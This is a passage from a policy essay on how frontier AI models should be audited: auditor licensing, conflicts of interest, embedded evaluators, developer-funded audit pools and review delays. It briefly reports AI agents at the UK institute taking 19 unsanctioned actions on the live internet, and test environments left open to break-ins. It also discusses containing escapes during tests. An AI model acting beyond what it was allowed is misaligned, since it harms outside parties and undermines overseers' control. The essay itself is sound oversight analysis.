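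California's main law creates a licence for auditors but doesn't require developers to hire a licensed one. Illinois requires audits by auditors who are competent and financially independent of the developers, but its law assigns nobody to check that they are. California expects auditors to be licensed by 2028, the year the Illinois audits begin, so the first audits may take place before many licensed auditors exist.

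Federal law may change this again. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws and would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, who wrote the original with her, had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

Supervision would take little of the public body's staff time. If five developers each had two audits a year, and two officials each spent 20 working days reviewing every audit, the reviews would take 400 working days, as much as a full test of one model in the earlier EU AI Office example. The supervisor would also need time for licensing, complaints and repeat tests, but a team of 30 could manage this.

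It is less clear whether the supervisor should keep testing models. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that it should not, because of the conflict of interest. An official whose test had missed a flaw might be reluctant to credit an auditor who found it. The Great American AI Act would nonetheless give the licensing to the US centre, which also tests models. There is a good reason to accept some conflict, since officials who stop running tests will soon struggle to notice when an auditor has set the token budget too low. The centre could limit the conflict by testing only to check a sample of the auditors' work.

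### Who sets the terms

Private auditing has a poor record when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank denied the top rating by one agency could go to another. Many of the top-rated securities contained risky mortgages. The companies' September accord with the White House also lets each developer choose its own auditor.

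Developers can also influence which findings count as serious. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyber attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Such a high threshold would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also exclude most of the flaws that public testers have found so far, including those in ChatGPT Agent.

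The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to admit to their offices are a mixed case. They are supposed to have privileges like those of employees and to see models before release. This could fill the clearest gap in the UK institute's work, since the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only when Anthropic's own staff used it. An evaluator on site every day can follow a model through training and ask the engineers about odd results.

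But the two companies invited these evaluators and can set the conditions of their stay. Anthropic has promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which leaves the company to judge what is enough, and disputes have already arisen over what the evaluators may publish. Evaluators and developers' staff also tend to know one another and think alike about risk, and working in the same office is unlikely to make them more critical of each other.

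*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes several rules to shift control away from the company:

- The auditor writes down before testing which questions it will ask and what access it needs, and the supervisor checks that the requests are reasonable.
- An arbitrator settles disputes over access, and its decision is binding.
- The auditor can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company gains nothing by withholding records.
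- The supervisor receives the full report, while the public gets a shorter statement of what the auditor tested, the result and its limits.

These rules would work for embedded evaluators as well, but only a law could impose them on an unwilling developer.

### When a private test reaches real companies

Private testers can also harm people outside the company. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and discovered break-ins that were possible because its contractor, Irregular, had left test environments connected to the internet. No outside supervisor was checking the contractor's environments.

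These cases do not show that private testers are more careless than public ones. The UK institute's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet the same month, after the institute had deliberately given them access. But the institute published an account of its failure, and it answers to ministers and Parliament, while a contractor answers mainly to its client.

Current proposals do little about this danger. *Key Institutional Considerations* would have the supervisor check auditors' physical and computer security, but mainly to protect developers' secrets, whereas Irregular's mistake endangered outsiders. The Great American AI Act would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. If that protection covers harm to third parties, a company that lost data because an auditor had misconfigured a network might be unable to sue the auditor. A licence should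 at least require auditors to check that test networks are sealed, watch dangerous runs live and report any escape to the supervisor.

### Making developers pay

Licensing alone does not stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations* therefore proposes a law requiring developers to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the auditor for each job and pay it for finishing agreed stages of work, regardless of the auditor's findings. A developer could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not pick a replacement. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and developers could not veto its use.

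American regulators already use similar systems. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. Public companies pay for the board that oversees their financial auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. Meta's funding of its Oversight Board is a looser precedent. Meta put an initial $130 million over six years into a trust for the board, an outside body that hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. That is about $21.7 million a year from one company, more than twice the US centre's appropriation, but Meta has no legal duty to keep the trust going.

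The paper recommends charging companies an evaluation fee but does not suggest an amount, and H.R. 9363 contains no fee. Such a fee could be small compared with the companies' other spending. If five developers equally split the cost of a public evaluator with a budget of $100 million a year, each would pay $20 million a year. The full $100 million is about 0.014% of the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The paper also recommends a sliding scale, which would charge smaller developers less.

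Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to audits that the audited company pays for directly. Several of the people who wrote *Key Institutional Considerations* belong to organisations that evaluate AI, so they might benefit from the common fund it supports. That is more a reason to examine the details, such as who sits on the committee that awards the work, than to reject the idea.

The usual objection to industry fees is that a regulator funded by companies will try not to upset them. The danger is greater here than for the accounting board because only a few developers would pay. If one of five equal payers stopped building frontier models, the evaluator would lose a fifth of its fee income. A compulsory fee reduces the danger because a company can't withhold it after a bad report, and a reserve could cover the loss of a payer for a year or two. Public money doesn't guarantee independence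 either. The US centre was funded by appropriations when the White House told it to stop publishing.

The comparison with medicines is also imperfect. A drug company pays for a review because it can't sell a new drug without one. An AI developer can release a model without the US centre's approval, so it has little reason to pay unless the law compels it.

### The cost of delay

Critics of heavier testing fear that it will delay useful products and help competitors abroad. The June executive order takes this side, stating that the voluntary framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Gottheimer and Lawler bill would allow the NSA 30 days to review a model and another 30 if necessary. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a full 60-day review would last about as long as the gap between releases.

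A delay of that length could be expensive, and the critics are right that a Chinese developer would not have to wait. But part of the review could run alongside the developer's own final checks. Late intervention also has drawbacks. Fable's customers lost the model for 19 days after they had started using it, which probably disrupted their work more than a later launch would have. Brundage and colleagues predict that credible audits would make businesses more confident about investing in AI and using it in sensitive work, but there is little experience to test this against.

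The bill limits delay by letting the developer release the model if the government misses its deadline. At 30 models a year and 60 days per review, the NSA would have about five reviews under way at any time. If it lacked the staff for five, some models would reach customers without a finished review, even though the law required one.
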